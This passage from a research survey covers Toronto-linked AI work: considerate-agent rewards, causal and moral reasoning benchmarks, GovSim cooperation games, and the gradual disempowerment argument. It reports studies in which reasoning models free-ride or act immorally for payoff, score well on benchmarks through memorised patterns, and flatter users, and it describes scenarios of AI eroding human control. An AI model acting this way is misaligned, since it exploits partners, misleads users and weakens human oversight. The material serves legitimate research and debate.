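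The simulation supplied the taboos, marked every offender and rewarded correct punishment, so the finding is about learning to enforce rules rather than learning good ones. The agents complied to avoid punishment, and an agent that could hide its violations would not have had that reason to comply. Still, the result suggests that developers who remove every apparently pointless rule from a training environment might also remove useful evidence about how enforcement works.

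### Who counts, and by how much

A considerate agent depends on its list of affected people and its estimates of what they value. If these are wrong, the extra reward may make it ignore people or harm them. In most of the 2022 experiments, the researchers gave the agent the correct value function. A real agent could try to infer people's values from their behaviour, but behaviour also reflects mistakes, habits and a lack of better options.

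Adding up different people's interests is just as difficult. If one person's value function runs from 0 to 10 and another's from 0 to 1,000, equal weights let the second person's trivial preferences outweigh the first person's vital ones. Rescaling the functions requires judging how much each person should count. In an earlier version of *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) also considered rewarding the agent according to how well the worst-off person would fare. That avoids adding people's rewards, but finding the worst-off person still requires a common scale. Whoever sets the weights also has considerable power, because a negative weight would reward the agent for harming someone.

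The kitchens and workshops demonstrate the mechanism well, but they are weak evidence that it would work in a real home, where people come and go while the robot works. The 2021 version includes a formula for agents that act at the same time, which gives the learner a share of the others' rewards at every step. The formula still assumes the others never adapt to what the learner does.

### Language-model agents

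McIlraith, Klassen and Alamdari suggested in 2023 that a sufficiently advanced language model might predict what people would believe in a given situation. An agent could then check whether moving the dishes would mislead anyone, without a hand-written model of each person.

Related work now examines how language models affect what people believe. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests, among other things, whether an assistant corrects a user's mistake without being asked. A simulated user sends a dense paragraph containing one false claim and no request, and another language model judges the reply. Failing to correct the claim differs from knocking over the warning sign because the user's false belief existed before the assistant did anything. The considerate reward covers both failures, but its capped version would give the assistant no credit for leaving the user better informed than before.

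*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes risks on a much larger scale than the kitchen experiments, which involved one person and two cupboards. AI agents could publish reports that other agents repeat, so that one error appears to come from several independent sources. An agent might also make trades that seem to confirm its own false market prediction. The Toronto formula could in principle penalise such effects, but it would need estimates of what a very large and changing audience had seen, believed and wanted.

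## Moral reasoning, causal reasoning and cooperation in language models

An agent that tries to consider other people has to predict what its actions will cause and how people will judge them. Zhijing Jin tests language models on both, and on whether several models can share a resource without using it up.

Most of her best-known work predates her move to Toronto. She received her doctorate from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and ETH Zürich in 2024 and was due to start at Toronto in July 2025, according to the University of Toronto's *New faculty spotlight*. Her study of moral exceptions dates from 2022, her causal reasoning tests Corr2Cause and CLadder from 2023, and the fishing simulation GovSim from April 2024. The 2024 trolley-problem study already lists Toronto among her affiliations, and two studies of cooperation came out in May and June 2025, shortly before the move.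 Her work since then includes a program that checks causal formulas and a study of elected leaders among AI agents, both from 2026.

### Corr2Cause: deducing causes from correlations

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, wanted to test causal logic separately from knowledge of the world. The variables in Corr2Cause are therefore just letters, so it doesn't help a model to have read that smoking causes cancer. Each question lists some correlations and asks whether a causal claim must follow. For example:

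- A correlates with C, and B correlates with C.
- A is independent of B.
- There are no other variables.
- Does A directly cause C?

C must have a direct link to both A and B, which leaves four possibilities. A could cause C, which causes B; B could cause C, which causes A; or C could cause both. In these three cases A and B would be correlated through C, but they are independent. That leaves only the fourth possibility, in which A and B both cause C, so the answer is yes. If the question gave only two variables and said they correlate, either could cause the other, and no claim about direction would follow.

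The researchers also had GPT-4 turn some questions into everyday stories. In one, ice cream sales correlate with swimming pool attendance, and GPT-4 correctly wrote that this does not prove that ice cream sales affect attendance. But its explanation gave hot weather as a possible common cause, although the question had ruled out any third variable. A yes/no score cannot detect this kind of error.

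The dataset has about 208,000 questions, 1,162 of them for testing. About 85% of the test answers are no, so a model that always says no would be about 85% accurate. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the true claims and few of the claims it labels true are false. GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100, compared with 20.4 for random guessing, and the best of the 17 models scored 33.4.

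Fine-tuning raised one model's score to 94.7, but the score fell to 55.5 when the researchers reworded the claims, for example from "directly causes" to "directly affects", and to 67.9 when they instead renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X. The model had apparently learned which phrases tend to go with which answer.

Models that reason at length before answering do much better. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, gave two of them a prompt naming the steps of a standard algorithm for finding causes. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66.3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.6. Splitting the steps into four separate prompts raised these scores to 83.8 and 79.8. The models can therefore follow a causal procedure, but this doesn't show that they would choose the right one unprompted. Both models date from early 2025, so current ones would probably score higher. Smaller open-weight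 models still score poorly. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, report a score of 34.5 for one with 32 billion parameters.

### CLadder: working out what a cause does

CLadder reverses the task. The model gets a description of what causes what, usually with some probabilities, and has to answer a yes/no question. The questions have three levels: seeing (do coffee drinkers get better marks?), doing (would making students drink coffee raise their marks?) and imagining (would Bob have scored lower without his coffee?).

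*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025) gives an example from the first level. Talent and effort both affect admission to elite institutions, and among admitted students, the correlation between talent and hard work is −0.66. The question is whether talent affects how hard these students work.

The answer is no, because selection alone can produce the correlation. Suppose half of all applicants are talented, half are hard-working, and the two traits are unrelated. A college admits everyone who has at least one of them. Then every admitted student without talent is hard-working, but only half of the talented ones are. The correlation among admitted students is −0.5, even though neither trait affects the other.

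Some questions on the third level need less reasoning than their label suggests. In one that *CausalEval* (2024) reproduces, a full moon affects the weather and a sprinkler, and both affect whether the ground is wet. The ground is wet 38% of the time without a full moon and 43% of the time with one. The model must say whether the full moon makes wet ground less likely through the weather and the sprinkler. Nothing in the example affects the moon, and the moon affects the ground only in these two ways, so a full moon raises the probability of wet ground by 43 − 38 = 5 percentage points. The answer is no, and the model needs only a subtraction to find it.

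In the original 2023 tests, GPT-4 answered 70.4% of all questions correctly and 62.1% of those on the third level, with a prompt that guided it through the steps. Guessing would give about 50%. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, recently used CLadder's own software to generate 9,866 questions and tested newer models:

| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
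|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

#### Do high scores show causal reasoning?

Clarke and colleagues think the models have probably learned CLadder's patterns instead. They trained a random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, on features such as the length of a question and the first two probabilities in it. The forest scored 86.8%, higher than any of the language models without extended reasoning. Many questions about the effect of an action can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities. In questions like the one about talent, the software always makes the answer no, unless the question asks whether talent does *not* affect effort. A model can therefore get every such question right by looking for the word "not".

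The researchers then deleted the description of what causes what, along with other background. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When the researchers removed probabilities that the calculation needs, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Copies of CLadder are widespread online, so many models probably trained on some of them.

This is strong evidence that a high CLadder score does not prove that a model reasons causally, but memorised patterns may not explain the whole score. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 points, which suggests that the model calculates at least some of its answers. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024) raised the concern that models might rely on everyday knowledge, but GPT-5.5 scored 95.2% on the questions designed to contradict common sense.

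The most damaging result comes from CounterBench, a similar test by another group, on which Clarke and colleagues report near-chance scores of 48.6% to 52.2% for every commercial model. Until someone explains a discrepancy in the results for the open-weight model OLMo 3.1 32B, these scores are weak evidence that the skill doesn't transfer at all. Clarke and colleagues report 50.4% for OLMo, while Dai and colleagues report 68.3% for the same model on the same test. The commercial models had to answer in one word, which may have lowered their scores, although GPT-5.5 scored only 50.3% even with extended reasoning. Dai and colleagues also consider CounterBench's questions ambiguous.

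CLadder also has faulty questions. Dai and colleagues checked 50 and found problems, such as missing information, in eight. If the same share (16%) of all the questions were faulty, a perfect reasoner that could only guess on those would score about 92%. CLadder is therefore no longer very useful for comparing the best models. Newer tests are closer to real work. In one set of results from *CausalDS* (2026), which tests data-analysis agents, GPT-6 passed 96.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 passed 81.0%.

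#### A checker for causal formulas

Jin's group at Toronto has worked on the opposite problem, where automatic grading can mark correct answers wrong. A causal question may ask for a formula such as P(recovery | do(drug)), the chance of recovery if doctors give someone the drug. This usually differs from P(recovery | drug), the chance among people who happen to take it, because those people may be sicker than others. But if a coin toss decides who takes the drug, the two are equal, and a grader that compares text would reject whichever formula doesn't match its answer key.

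He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, wrote a program called DoVerifier to solve this. It applies every rewriting rule that the causal graph allows to the model's formula, then to each result, until it reaches the reference answer or has no formulas left to try. On CLadder, it raised the share of Mistral-7B's answers counted as correct from 58% to 94%. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose only from 88% to 90%. DoVerifier can confirm that two formulas are equivalent only under a given graph, so it cannot detect errors in the graph itself.

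### When people would break a rule

Jin's work on moral reasoning compares models with people. Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, used 148 scenarios about three rules: don't jump a queue, don't interfere with other people's property, and don't "cannonball" into the pool at a summer camp. The researchers invented the last rule so that no model could have seen it before. For each scenario, people in the United States said whether breaking the rule would be acceptable:

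| Scenario | Said yes |
|---|---|
| Someone whose flight leaves in three hours skips the queue | 5% |
| A diabetic who urgently needs sugar skips the queue | 88% |
| Hank breaks all his neighbour's windows for 100 dollars | 3% |
| Hank paints over a mural by his neighbour's daughter because a stranger will otherwise kill his son | 87% |
| The rule protects artwork from splashes, and a child jumps in quietly but with a big splash | 32% |
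| The rule protects an art class from noise, and a child jumps in to escape a bee | 70% |

The scenarios vary the purpose of the rule, who benefits from breaking it and who gets hurt. A child who cannonballs quietly would have a good excuse if the rule were meant to prevent noise, but in that scenario it is meant to prevent splashing. A model that has only learned that cannonballing is forbidden cannot distinguish these two cases.

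The models had to predict the majority's answer. The researchers prompted InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, to consider these factors before deciding, and it beat seven existing models by 6.2 points on the F1 score. Since the prompt supplied the relevant considerations, the gain is stronger evidence for the psychological theory behind the prompt than for the model's own moral judgment.

#### Trolley problems in 107 languages

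In the trolley problem, a runaway train will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The Moral Machine, an online experiment from 2018, replaced the train with a self-driving car and collected about 40 million answers from around the world. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) gave similar dilemmas to 19 language models in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*.

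The researchers wrote 460 scenarios in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and presented the two options in both orders, producing 98,440 versions. The scenarios measure six preferences, such as saving the young over the old or more lives over fewer. To stop models from refusing to choose, the researchers included the start of the answer in the prompt, ending with the words "it should save".

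Very few models matched human preferences well overall. Their agreement with people varied between languages but was not clearly worse in languages with little training text. This is reassuring, because a model that learned moral judgments mostly from English text might be expected to do worse in other languages. Machine translation adds some uncertainty, though the researchers had people check its quality in 44 languages.

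#### Does agreement with a survey measure moral reasoning?

The alignment score measures how well a model predicts moral opinion, which is useful but different from measuring how well the model would treat people. Moral Machine respondents tended to save people of higher social status, such as executives, over homeless people. A model that shared this preference would score better on alignment but treat people worse. Jin and colleagues say that their data describe human judgments and do not prescribe how a system should act.

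Treating the majority opinion as the right answer also hides disagreement. In the bee scenario, a model gets full marks for saying yes, though 30% of respondents said no. A model can also give the popular answer for a bad reason, as GPT-4 did in the ice cream example.

The study of exceptions tests reasoning better because it changes one detail at a time and checks whether the model's answer changes as people's do. A model whose answers match people's moral judgments may still not act on those judgments. Jin's work on cooperation puts models in situations where they can gain by acting badly.

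### GovSim: five agents and a lake

Giorgio Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced GovSim in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In its fishing scenario, five copies of the same language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month goes like this:

1. Each agent learns how many fish are left and privately decides how many to catch.
2. The simulation carries out all the catches at once and reveals who took what.
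3. The agents talk. They can agree on limits, but nothing forces them to keep their word.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes. If fewer than 5 tonnes are left, the stock collapses for good.

If every agent takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 remain and double to 100, so the agents can keep fishing at this rate forever. If every agent takes 12, only 40 remain, which double to 80. The next month 20 remain and double to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake.

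Two other scenarios, about a shared pasture and a polluted river, work the same way. The agents succeed if the resource lasts 12 months. In an early version of the paper, only two of 15 models achieved a sustainable outcome. In the final version, even the best model succeeded in less than 54% of runs. The agents did worse when they could not talk. In another test, a disruption to an established group increased inequality and sometimes ended cooperation.

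The researchers also tried a prompt based on universalisation, the moral idea of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. They told each agent that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, which was 10 tonnes when the lake held 100 and 6 when it held 60. With this prompt, the agents managed the resource significantly better. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) confirmed that large models could cooperate with or without the prompt, while smaller ones failed without it.

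This is weaker evidence for moral thinking than it seems, because the prompt also includes the fishing limit, which the agents would otherwise have to calculate. They may have overfished because they could not work out the limit, not because they were selfish. Testing a prompt that gave only the limit, without mentioning everyone else, would help to separate the two explanations. Either way, GovSim tests whether agents cooperate without any change to their reward, whereas Sheila McIlraith's group changes the reward to make agents considerate.

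### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

More capable models did better in GovSim, but later studies by Jin and her colleagues had less encouraging results. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) used a public goods game, in which players choose how much to put into a shared pot that grows and is then divided equally. With four players and a pot that grows by 60%, each dollar contributed is worth $1.60 to the group but returns only 40 cents to the player who contributed it. Everyone gains if all contribute, but each player does better by contributing nothing. The agents could also join a group whose members could pay to punish or reward each other. Some ordinary language models kept up high levels of cooperation, while reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series often became free-riders.

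*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) put such games into stories where the profitable choice is clearly immoral. No model always behaved morally. GPT-4o-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, had the highest morality score, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, which can both reason at length, had the lowest. Models often behaved worst when their opponent had behaved badly, or in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does.

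The results may be compatible with GovSim's. Overfishing soon ruins everyone, including the agent that does it, so an agent that thinks ahead has a selfish reason to hold back. In a public goods game, an agent that thinks ahead finds that it earns more by free-riding. Better reasoning could therefore make agents follow incentives more closely, which would be good or bad depending on the incentives. But models from different companies differ in much more than reasoning. A fairer test would run the same model with reasoning turned on and off. These studies also used models from 2024 and 2025, so they do not establish how the strongest current models behave.

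#### From games to deployed agents

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about overfishing and the prisoner's dilemma, so they may recognise the game and repeat what the literature recommends. Changing the story only partly solves this, since the arithmetic stays the same. Small changes in wording can also change a model's answers. In the CLadder tests by Clarke and colleagues, GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but got it wrong on almost every attempt after they removed "hard" from "hard-working". A cooperation score from a single prompt is therefore not very reliable, and researchers should report results for several wordings.

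Deployed agents also work under different conditions. They may meet agents from other companies, and they answer to users who can correct them or shut them down. Good behaviour in a simulated fishing game is therefore only weak evidence of how an agent will behave when the stakes are real. The games can still reveal a weakness before it costs anyone money. If an agent exploits its partners in a simple game, a company has reason to check whether the agent does the same when it negotiates prices.

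Newer studies examine which institutions help agents cooperate. In January 2026, Siyue Ren and colleagues proposed using reputation to improve cooperation, and in April, Ryan Faulkner, Jin and colleagues studied groups of agents with elected leaders. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses GovSim to study agents that govern themselves. A test closer to deployment would have agents from several companies share a limited resource they need for their work, such as computing time.

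## The gradual disempowerment argument

AI agents could follow instructions, cooperate well and still leave people with less and less say over how society runs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this loss of influence could become permanent without any AI system trying to seize power. They would count a permanent loss as an existential catastrophe even if people went on living comfortably, and they think it could also end in extinction.

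Toronto's part in the paper was small. David Duvenaud, the last of the six authors, was the only one at the university. The paper also cites work on competition between states by Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at Toronto. The joint first authors are Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems research group at Charles University in Prague, and Raymond Douglas, of Telic Research. Kulveit's group led the work, according to *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Duvenaud credits Kulveit with developing the part about culture. In July 2025 the authors published an 11-page version at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

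### The argument in steps

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way in two ways. One is explicit control, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is implicit: these systems need people to do the work, pay taxes and serve in armies, so they cannot neglect people too badly.
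3. AI that does most work better and at lower cost removes this need.
4. Competition rewards whoever makes the switch. A company that insists on human decisions loses customers to one that doesn't, and governments fear falling behind their rivals in the same way.
5. Explicit control then weakens as well. A strike is no threat if AI does the work, and people without wages have little to spend.
6. Each weakened system helps to weaken the others, until people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

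Society as a whole could drift away from what people want even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but no longer control anything important. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

### A government that no longer needs wages

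American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. A hypothetical country with the same share, a $1,000 billion economy and a 30% tax on all income would collect $300 billion, including $180 billion from wages. If AI then made the economy four times as large while total wages fell to $200 billion, the government would collect $1,200 billion, but only $60 billion, or 5%, would come from wages.

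This government could easily pay everyone a generous income. But it has lost a strong reason to care whether its citizens are healthy, educated or free to start businesses, because its revenue now depends on data centres and power stations.

In the past, a government that neglected its people risked a revolt, which its soldiers might refuse to put down. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would reduce both risks. Citizens who live on government payments also depend on the state much more than it depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because redistribution solves the economic problem by relying on a state that is becoming less responsive.

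In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud described the politics that might follow. If government payments are the only source of income, people get ahead by campaigning for a larger share. Millions of people would have the time to do this every day, and a government might restrict their freedom to protest just to stay stable.

Culture could make this harder to resist. The companies that profit from AI can fund lobbying and buy media outlets, while their products write much of what people read and act as friends and advisers. Harmful beliefs used to be self-limiting because groups ruined by their beliefs tended to disappear. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting violence and sex. Beliefs that AI systems pass to each other would not need healthy human followers to spread.

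If the public comes to see human judges and surgeons as dangerously unreliable, voters will support removing the rules that require humans in those jobs. AI companies will then grow richer and have more to spend on persuasion. Duvenaud thinks life could be pleasant for a long time under these conditions. He expects the danger to come later, when the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce again.

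### How far the comparison with oil states holds

The main real-world evidence comes from rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who pay no tax participate less in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. They also cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that European states became more responsive because they needed their people's taxes and military service.

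*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and says that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil money on public jobs, health care and subsidies for citizens. Many citizens there live comfortably but have little say in government, so the two countries are better evidence for relative than for absolute disempowerment.

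Political scientists also disagree about whether oil causes autocracy. In 2001 Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it discovered oil and still is, so good institutions can survive a large income that does not come from wages.

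But oil replaces only part of what a state needs from its people. Norway still depends on its teachers, soldiers and engineers, and AI might replace them too. Oil states are reasonable evidence that the source of a government's money affects how it treats its citizens, but weak evidence about a state that needs nothing from them, because no such state has ever existed.

### Would well-behaved AI protect people?

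Tom Davidson, who has studied how AI could help a small group carry out a coup, gives a detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that wages may disappear but doubts that humanity as a whole would lose power:

- People own the capital, including the AI systems. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50%.
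- AI may produce most culture, but people with money will still choose what to consume. Those whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are flourishing.
- A few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. With honest AI advisers to warn them, they should be able to see the danger and agree to avoid it.

Davidson expects these dynamics to concentrate power in a small elite. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. He adds that a slow problem leaves time to respond.

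Duvenaud agrees that good AI advice is the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts it will be enough. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as he says happened before the First World War. Governments may also refuse to let citizens have AI that is fully on their side. An assistant that could organise an effective protest would threaten the government, so the public might get a restricted version while officials keep the full one.

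#### Owners and voters

Duvenaud uses the English aristocracy to show that ownership is fragile. It had land and political connections but missed most of the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He also pointed out in 2025 that ordinary people could not buy shares in private AI companies such as Anthropic and xAI. Both examples show that existing owners can lose out, but the gains went to other people, which fits Davidson's prediction at least as well as it fits the loss of all human control.

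Duvenaud's other example is the monarchy, which went from absolute power to a ceremonial role. Parts of that change were sudden or violent, since Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649 and James II lost his throne in the revolution of 1688. An AI version of this history would look more like the sudden takeover that the argument is meant not to depend on.

A stronger reply is that property exists only as long as courts and police enforce it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments may never recover from one bad law. Voters could block such a law while their votes still count. Duvenaud expects them to keep electing politicians who promise to protect human jobs. In the interview's published highlights, he is pessimistic because any party that wins will face the same competitive pressure and break the promise.

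Even if Davidson is right, most people lose their influence, so the disagreement matters mainly for choosing remedies. If the danger is a small elite, the priority is to prevent coups and monopolies. If even the elite cannot escape competition, rivals need to reach agreements, and giving more power to the leaders might make that easier.

Part of the dispute also comes from the word "aligned". Davidson imagines an AI that serves a person, but a tax authority's AI will probably serve the tax authority. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says the problem would be solved by corrigible AI, which is roughly AI that lets people correct it. But this would help citizens only if they were among those entitled to correct the tax authority's system.

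Davidson himself describes a scenario in which everyone might lose power. About 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries compete. People come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and they start to accept AI systems spending resources on their own projects. Those who insist on honest AI become a shrinking minority. The scenario requires AI that is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. Davidson doubts this state would last, because people would use AI to improve alignment.

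### Resistance, and the difficulty of testing the claim

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument leaves out conflict. In his reading, every feedback loop in the gradual disempowerment paper makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He points out that people act on what they expect. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Similarly, fear of AI could cause mass movements, or even major conflict, before AI becomes powerful enough to displace anyone.

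This is a fair criticism of the paper's emphasis, though the paper discusses attempts to resist and why they might backfire. Duvenaud also expects widespread protest. The argument gives reasons why resistance would be difficult but does not prove it would fail, and Kulveit and colleagues say people can still intervene.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions the first step of the argument, objecting that institutions may already serve people less well than the argument assumes. If so, the democratic corrections that many remedies rely on may be too weak to work.

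Another complaint is that the claim is too vague to test. After *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared on an online forum, a commenter asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. Testing the claim is difficult because good and bad futures could produce the same data. Duvenaud compares humanity to a turkey that takes each meal as proof of the farmer's goodwill. He once suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases, because a sharp fall might mean that people had stopped meeting each other, but a fall might also mean that public health had improved.

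The argument is hard to refute as a whole because it treats prosperity as a possible warning sign, but its individual steps are easier to check. Researchers could test whether governments spend less on education as taxes on wages become a smaller share of their revenue, or whether companies that remove human approval from decisions take business from those that keep it.

Duvenaud's own forecast also depends largely on which futures he counts as bad. He put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%, defining doom as the destruction of almost everything he values. That figure covers all causes, and the future he considers most likely is partial disempowerment followed by a faster takeover or a failure of alignment. If he counted a world of flourishing, competing AI systems as a success, his estimate would fall to 5% or 10%.

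### Measurements and models

The largest relevant dataset concerns individuals. Sharma and McCain, who were at Anthropic, wrote *Who's in Charge?* (2026) with Duvenaud and Douglas. They used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for those that could give users false beliefs, replace users' value judgments with the AI's, or lead users to act against their own values.

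The most common severe problem was a risk of false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Some users asked Claude to write every message in a romantic relationship and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later regretted it, including one who wrote, "it wasn't me".

Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and a change in who gives feedback could explain it. Users also gave these conversations more positive ratings than average.

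The study provides little evidence about whether institutions still need people, which is the core of the argument. A person can follow bad advice from a chatbot without losing a vote or a job. The ratings are more relevant because they suggest that companies competing to satisfy users may have a reason to offer AI that weakens those users' judgment.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) offer a way to measure institutions directly. They define a decisive coalition as a group of decision-makers that can settle the outcome, and call it minimal if losing any one member would end that power.

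In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members are enough to make a decision, so there are ten possible minimal coalitions, all human. If AI systems replace two of the members, only one of the ten coalitions is still all human, even though people still hold a majority of seats. If AI systems take a third seat, no all-human coalition is left, and the three AI systems can decide everything by themselves.

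Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways for people to lose power: fewer people make decisions, AI systems gain votes, or AI systems choose which options reach the people who vote. The end point is a single minimal coalition that decides everything, which could consist of a few people, as in Davidson's outcome. The model makes the claim more precise, but researchers still have to find out who really decides. If they counted only seats, five people who always approve an AI's recommendation would look like a fully human committee.

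Kulveit and colleagues propose simpler indicators:

- AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital
- the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems mostly make
- the share of popular content that people create
- the complexity of new laws, as a rough sign of whether people can understand them

*Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, already collects some measures of this kind. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that AI use is a poor measure of lost power, since a programmer who has AI write all her code may be able to do far more than before. The post suggests adding interviews with people who use AI in each field.

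Kulveit and Deger Turan, another of the paper's authors, are also working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would turn the dispute into specific questions for forecasters. Duvenaud says he has done little of this work. He warns that people will fight over the definitions once money depends on them. If a law guaranteed humans 10% of national income, for example, hybrids of people and AI might demand to count as human.

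### Is any good arrangement stable?

Duvenaud, Kulveit, Douglas and Nora Ammann organised a workshop alongside ICML on 14 July 2025 on what would have to replace the old reason to treat people well if AI removes it (Schaeffer, 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). The Schwartz Reisman Institute says it supported the workshop. In the announcement, the organisers asked which good equilibria, "if any", would be stable after AI surpasses human abilities. An equilibrium here is an arrangement that can last because nobody has both the motive and the power to upset it.

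The philosopher Joe Carlsmith opened with the hardest case, asking whether anyone can compete with "locusts", who use all their resources to multiply as fast as possible. Suppose locusts grow by 10% a year, and a society that spends a little on art and leisure grows by 9%. If they start equal, the society has 29% of their combined wealth after 100 years and about 1% after 500. The society is still vastly richer than at the start, so its survival depends on whether the locusts respect its property.

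MacInnes and Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, disagreed about how strong such pressure is between countries. MacInnes argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Patell replied with a model in which two states can reach an equilibrium that preserves welfare. Davidson makes a similar point about rival leaders, who deal with each other repeatedly and can punish anyone who breaks an agreement. The number of competitors is probably crucial, since an agreement among 20 is harder to monitor than one between two.

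Other speakers proposed arrangements that the *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes briefly:

- Powerful AI systems could care for people roughly as parents care for children. Richard Ngo called this a healthy asymmetric relation, but children grow up and people in this arrangement might not.
- Countries could agree to limit AI to tools and avoid systems that act independently. Any country that broke the agreement might gain a large advantage.
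- Many groups could develop technology independently so that no single one dominates. This guards against a dictator but leaves the competition in place.
- Better democratic institutions could give each citizen an AI delegate to represent them. This helps only if governments allow delegates that oppose them.

Duvenaud concluded that nobody had proposed an especially plausible scenario in which powerful AI keeps respecting human interests. The best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He worried that the workshop would give the impression that experts had the problem under control.

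The organisers held a second workshop in San Diego in December 2025. The draft programme added economists' questions to the philosophical ones. For example, Beren Millidge was listed to speak on when competition leads to values that people would recognise. A third workshop, announced for Berkeley in May 2026, focused on how political systems could adapt when they no longer need people.

In his interview, Duvenaud said that the only stable good outcomes he could see involve strong global coordination, which could also lock in a bad system. AI may eventually make agreements much easier to enforce. For example, the United States and China could both inspect an AI system and confirm that it would uphold a treaty. Nicolas Papernot's work on cryptographic auditing is a more modest version of this idea. The question for Duvenaud is whether such tools will arrive while people can still shape the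 agreement.

### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support people. They expect these measures to delay disempowerment at best. The more a rule reduces profits, the harder companies will try to avoid it, and countries that adopt it alone may fall behind those that don't.

Another problem with a tax on AI is that it makes the government depend on AI revenue, as in the example above. *Token Taxes* recommends passing the tax early, while governments still have a reason to look after their citizens. A constitutional rule that sent the money straight to citizens would also help, but a government independent enough of its citizens could change it.

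Duvenaud would like AI to help people foresee the results of their choices. He and a few others are training language models only on text from before a certain date. A model trained on text up to 1970, for example, could be tested on predicting events in 1975, and its accuracy would show which kinds of forecast to trust. The eventual aim is to forecast what would happen under different policies. The main difficulty is keeping later information out of the training text. Even the questions can reveal the answers, since people mostly ask about a particular war because it happened.

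He also wants more attention paid to AI constitutions, the written principles that companies train their models to follow. If most people get their information through a few AI assistants, these documents could influence public opinion more than many laws do.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as government, the military and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to test whether they could take decisions back from AI. Such testing may be the most practical proposal, because it doesn't require anyone to settle the larger argument first. A tax office could run one branch without AI for a week each year to see whether the staff still know how to do the work.

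## Dual appointments and the movement of researchers to AI companies

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which warns about the growing power of AI companies among other things, appeared three months after David Duvenaud, who co-wrote it, stopped working for an AI company. Several of his Toronto colleagues have also worked for AI companies, some while they were professors. A dual appointment, in which an academic holds university and company posts at the same time, gives the academic access to models that a university could not afford to train. It may also make the academic less willing to criticise the company.

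| Toronto professor | Company post | Dates |
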